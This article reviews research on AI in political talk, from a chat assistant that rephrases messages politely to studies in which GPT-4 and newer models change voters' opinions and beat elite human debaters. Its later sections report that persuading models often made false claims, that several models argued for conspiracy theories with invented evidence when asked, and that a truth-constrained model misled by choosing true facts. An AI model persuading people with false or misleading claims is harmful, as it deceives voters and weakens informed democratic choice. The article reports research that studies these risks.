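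The preprint acknowledges that the assistant might help only people who don't know AI is involved. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) gives reason to expect this, reporting that people who learn they are dealing with a machine tend to see it as cold and strategic, even if they could not have told its messages from a person's. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) is more encouraging. It tested a bot that introduces arguments a group has not yet considered, and the bot broadened the discussion even when the researchers labelled it as AI. But that bot posted under its own name, and people may accept a new argument from a machine more readily than sympathy they thought came from a person.

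Leaving the content alone also has a drawback, because the assistant could make a false claim more polite without correcting it. Busby told The Daily Universe that because the team worked hard to preserve each person's stance, "we didn't correct any misinformation people provided to each other."

### Does it work outside the experiment?

The experiment covered one topic, in short, anonymous text chats between paid participants. According to the preprint, none of the conversations were very toxic. Social media arguments often are, and people there can leave, bring in friends or play to an audience. Bail said in Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the team had not designed the tool to rescue people who were already fighting.

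The closest thing to a real-world test came later, when, as Bail told Big Think, the neighbourhood social network Nextdoor ran a version of the tool for a year in a large field experiment and toxic language fell by about 15%. This suggests that people will use such a tool on a real platform, even where the conversation is already hostile. But some of the drop could come from replacing rude sentences with polite ones, and it does not measure whether readers felt better understood or came to respect their opponents more. So there is some evidence that the tool improves language outside a research chat room, but not yet that it increases democratic reciprocity there.

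Research by other teams supports the idea that wording matters. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) used a language model to vary the tone of political messages, whether they gave reasons and whether they showed willingness to compromise. They studied how people in the United States and Britain replied. Together, the three features made a high-quality reply about 1.6 to 2 times as likely and made people more open to other views. As in the gun-control chats, political attitudes did not change. The study extends the finding to other issues and a second country, but it is not a replication because nobody had an assistant while talking to a live partner.

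Platforms may have their own reasons to hesitate. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments on simulated social media in which AI summaries improved the quality of users' comments but people engaged less. A company that earns money from users' attention may not accept lower engagement, even if its users would be better off.

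It is also unclear how much politics more widely would benefit from better conversations. Argyle and colleagues hope that greater reciprocity will spread to other parts of political life. In earlier experiments without AI, Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, found that a friendly conversation could make people warmer towards the other party's voters, but not towards its politicians, and did not change their attitudes to democratic accountability. The BYU team also assigned the conversation partners, so its study does not show whom people would choose to talk to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) points out that studies of this kind leave open what happens when better communication changes who talks to whom.

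Argyle and the BYU group have since turned to teaching people to disagree well on their own. *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Democratic Skills*, from the Social Science and AI Lab, describes a project in which one AI agent coaches people in political disagreement and another lets them practise without risking their real relationships. The team then plans to test whether the skills carry over to conversations with other people. Argyle co-wrote a paper on the idea, "Productive Disagreement as a Skill," which the lab listed for a 2026 political science conference. Braver Angels, an American group that works to reduce political division, is testing a similar practice tool, *Depolarization Dōjō*. If coaching works, people would choose their own words, and the benefit might outlast a single chat. The lab has described the plan but has not yet reported results.

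## How persuasive is AI, and does it matter why?

Argyle's group had designed its chat assistant not to change people's opinions, but in their next experiments they asked GPT-4 to do so. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that the model could shift Americans' views on immigration and schooling by a few points. To their surprise, neither tailoring the message to the reader nor holding a conversation instead of sending a single text made much difference.

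### GPT-4 as a hired persuader

Psychologists who study persuasion often use a confederate, someone who works for the researchers and follows a script. Argyle and colleagues argue that a language model can do the job of a "very well-trained confederate" cheaply, for thousands of people at once and in a consistent tone. It also words each message slightly differently, so the result is less likely to depend on one phrase that happens to work well.

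The team used GPT-4 to test two theories. The first is customization, the idea that a message works better if it fits the recipient's traits and beliefs. Political campaigns act on this idea when they microtarget. The second concerns elaboration, or how hard people think about a message. According to the elaboration likelihood model, people who weigh the arguments and raise questions should change their minds more, and for longer, than people who rely on superficial cues. But thinking hard can also help people find objections.

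Earlier researchers had struggled to isolate either process. If a person writes a tailored message, the recipient may respond to the personal attention rather than the tailoring. GPT-4 can write tailored and untailored messages equally fast and in the same style.

In May 2024 the team ran one experiment on immigration (1,862 people) and another on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom (1,819 people). Participants answered three policy questions, went through a randomly chosen condition and answered the same questions again. GPT-4 argued against whatever view they had started with, in one of four ways:

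- Generic message: GPT-4 wrote a single persuasive text without knowing anything about the reader.
- Microtargeted message: GPT-4 wrote a single text to suit the reader's age, religion, job, party and other traits, without mentioning them.
- Direct argument: GPT-4 gave reasons and responded to the participant over six turns.
- Motivational interview: over six turns, GPT-4 asked questions that were meant to help participants find their own reasons to change their minds. This technique comes from counselling, and GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce new arguments.

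One control group read a message about board games, and the other had a six-turn chat about them. The team expected the four strategies to be increasingly persuasive in the order listed, from the generic message to the motivational interview.

All the strategies moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the controls, except the motivational interview on immigration, which had no clear effect. People's willingness to vote for a candidate who shared GPT-4's assigned position shifted by a similar amount. The first three strategies did about equally well and the motivational interview was often the weakest, which was not the predicted order.

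GPT-4 also received the participant's background in both kinds of conversation, so the conversations differed from the generic message in being both tailored and interactive. Comparing them with the microtargeted message is a fairer test of conversation. Because no group had an untailored conversation, the experiments can't show whether tailoring matters more when people can answer back.

### What a null result rules out

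Finding no significant difference between two strategies does not prove that they work equally well. It depends on the study's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if one exists. Argyle and colleagues report enough power to detect differences of 2 points or more, and a later check put the limit at about 1.5. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detection, in which case

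smallest difference a study can reliably detect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

If the limit is 2 points, the standard error is about 0.7 points and the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 points either way. Even if two strategies had scored the same, one could really be up to 1.4 points better. For a message that moves people by 3 points, that would be an improvement of almost half. The experiments therefore rule out the large gains that both theories had led researchers to expect, but not smaller gains that a campaign might still care about.

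*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger British study, could detect smaller differences. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point. This agrees well with Argyle's result on customization. Other researchers, including Salvi and colleagues in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had found larger benefits, so the question is not entirely settled.

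Argyle's result on conversation has held up less well. In the British study, conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. But the two results may be compatible, because on a 3-point effect those gains are only 1.2 to 1.6 points, which Argyle's experiments could easily have missed. The British conversations also lasted nine minutes on average, while Argyle's lasted a few minutes at most, and her team had warned that longer ones might work differently.

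### Agreeing more without respecting more

Argyle and colleagues also asked whether people who moved towards their opponents' position came to respect those opponents more. Mostly they did not, and democratic reciprocity rose clearly only in the two kinds of conversation about schools. The team suspects this was because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance of diversity in those conversations, so respect for other views was part of the message.

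In this study, people's opinions changed but their reciprocity mostly did not. The chat assistant had somewhat increased reciprocity without changing opinions on guns. The two studies used different topics and methods, but together they suggest that disagreement is not the only reason people dislike their opponents. Better arguments may reduce disagreement over policy without reducing hostility.

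### "Very good, but likely not superhuman"

In December 2025 *Science* published the British study with a commentary by Argyle (2025), *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. She also discussed a study that appeared in *Nature* the same day. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. More than 5,800 people took part, and another 500 discussed a local ballot measure in Massachusetts.

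Both teams found that the best models moved opinions on a political issue by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Argyle concluded that AI persuades people very well on a typical political issue but is "likely not superhuman," partly because people hold some political views much more firmly than others. The effects on support for candidates were several points smaller and less consistent than those on issues, and were weakest in the United States. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

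Argyle was not very worried about personalization, because Lin and colleagues had found no gain from it and the British study had found only a very small one. The amount of information mattered far more. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the effect rose from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of attitude change. Lin and colleagues also found that models persuaded much less when they had to avoid factual claims.

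This may help explain why the motivational interview did badly in Argyle's experiments. It was the only strategy in which GPT-4 was told not to offer new arguments. The British study also found that deep canvassing, which similarly relies on listening and asking questions, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

Argyle was alarmed that many of the claims were false. Between 15% and 40% of the claims in the British study were probably misinformation, depending on the model. When told to use a lot of information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims seemed to persuade as well as true ones. In the *Nature* study, models arguing for the right made more false claims than those arguing for the left in all three countries. Argyle called political decisions based on such material "a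 fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance."

The reason AI persuades therefore matters for what governments should do about it. Restricting access to personal data would be an obvious defence if AI persuaded mainly by tailoring messages to each person, but it will achieve little if AI persuades mainly through the number of claims it makes. In that case, checking the models' claims becomes more important.

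### AI against champion debaters

Neither study in Argyle's commentary compared AI with a human persuader, so the judgement that AI was "likely not superhuman" rested on indirect evidence. Direct comparisons followed within months. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested newer models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a paper Argyle gave comments on. On letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition, conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign video. But the video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation had seven turns, so people spent more time with the AI.

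*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) sets a much tougher test for the AI. In 18,978 text conversations, people in Britain talked to an AI or to a human persuader without being told which. Three of the four experiments measured opinions on ten policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, in points out of 100, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

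| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

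In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. So Argyle's judgment that AI is "likely not superhuman" at persuasion no longer holds for text conversations with strangers.

The AI's advantage seems to come largely from speed. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and it only tied with the coached debaters. A campaign wouldn't have to impose these limits on its chatbot, so it would get the full benefit. But the result suggests that the AI wins by saying more rather than by finding arguments a champion debater would miss.

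It is harder to show that the number of claims itself changes minds, because slowing the AI down also shortened its messages, and people felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less. Chen and colleagues found that instructing GPT-4.1 to rely on information made it less persuasive, cutting its effect from 17 to 13 percentage points, though the same instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok. Using many facts is probably a good strategy in general, but it doesn't suit every model.

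Speaking is also much faster than typing, so people might do better face to face. The persuaders were all strangers, whereas the people in Argyle's dissertation were trying to sway friends and relatives, who may trust them in a way they would not trust a chatbot.

### Can developers make AI persuade honestly?

Argyle's warning about misinformation has held up better than her judgement about human persuaders. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied (correlation 0.05). People said they learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

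In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against, so it was not clearly better at debunking conspiracy theories than at promoting them.

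The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed (11.0 points). Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. When it did argue for the theory, it still raised belief somewhat by selecting true facts that gave a false impression, which checking individual claims would not catch.

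Newer models differ widely in their willingness to promote conspiracy theories. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote one and allowed it to invent evidence, it usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and belief rose by 16 to 23 points. So developers can build a model that resists such requests, but someone who wants to mislead people can choose a different model.

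Telling a model to be truthful does not always work either. In a comment quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that the models in the *Nature* study were given this instruction and still made inaccurate claims, unevenly across the political spectrum. More encouragingly, Costello and colleagues found that correcting the false claims straight afterwards brought belief below where it had started. People were also much less willing to post in favour of a conspiracy theory than against one, even when the AI had changed their private beliefs by similar amounts. Outside an experiment, though, someone has to notice the false claims and correct them.

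### Will people talk politics with a chatbot?

All these experiments paid people to take part. In ordinary life a message has to reach someone before it can persuade them, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is the easy part. Getting people's attention is difficult, in Simon's view, and changing an opinion they already hold is even harder. The problem of attention alone shrinks the effect a great deal, as a rough calculation shows:

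average change among everyone contacted = share who have the conversation × change among those who do

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI shifted paid participants' views by 12.9 points, measured right after the conversation. If a campaign invited a million voters to chat and 1% stayed long enough to be persuaded as much, the average change across the million would be 0.13 points. When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, which would reduce that average to 0.02. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither were the effects of the AI and the human persuaders on donations.

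Zhongren Chen and colleagues, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), estimated that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, including the cost of getting the voter's attention, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. They still thought chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democracy, because it is hard to get large numbers of people to use them for this. A campaign's chatbot may also be less persuasive if people think it is politically biased, as the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) suggests.

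These arguments apply best to a campaign that has to find its own audience. They are less reassuring about the general-purpose chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already use every week, sometimes to ask about politics. The companies that run these chatbots already have an audience and, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, can decide which positions their models will argue for. Repeated conversations might also sustain an effect that fades after a single conversation, but the experiments so far have not tested this.
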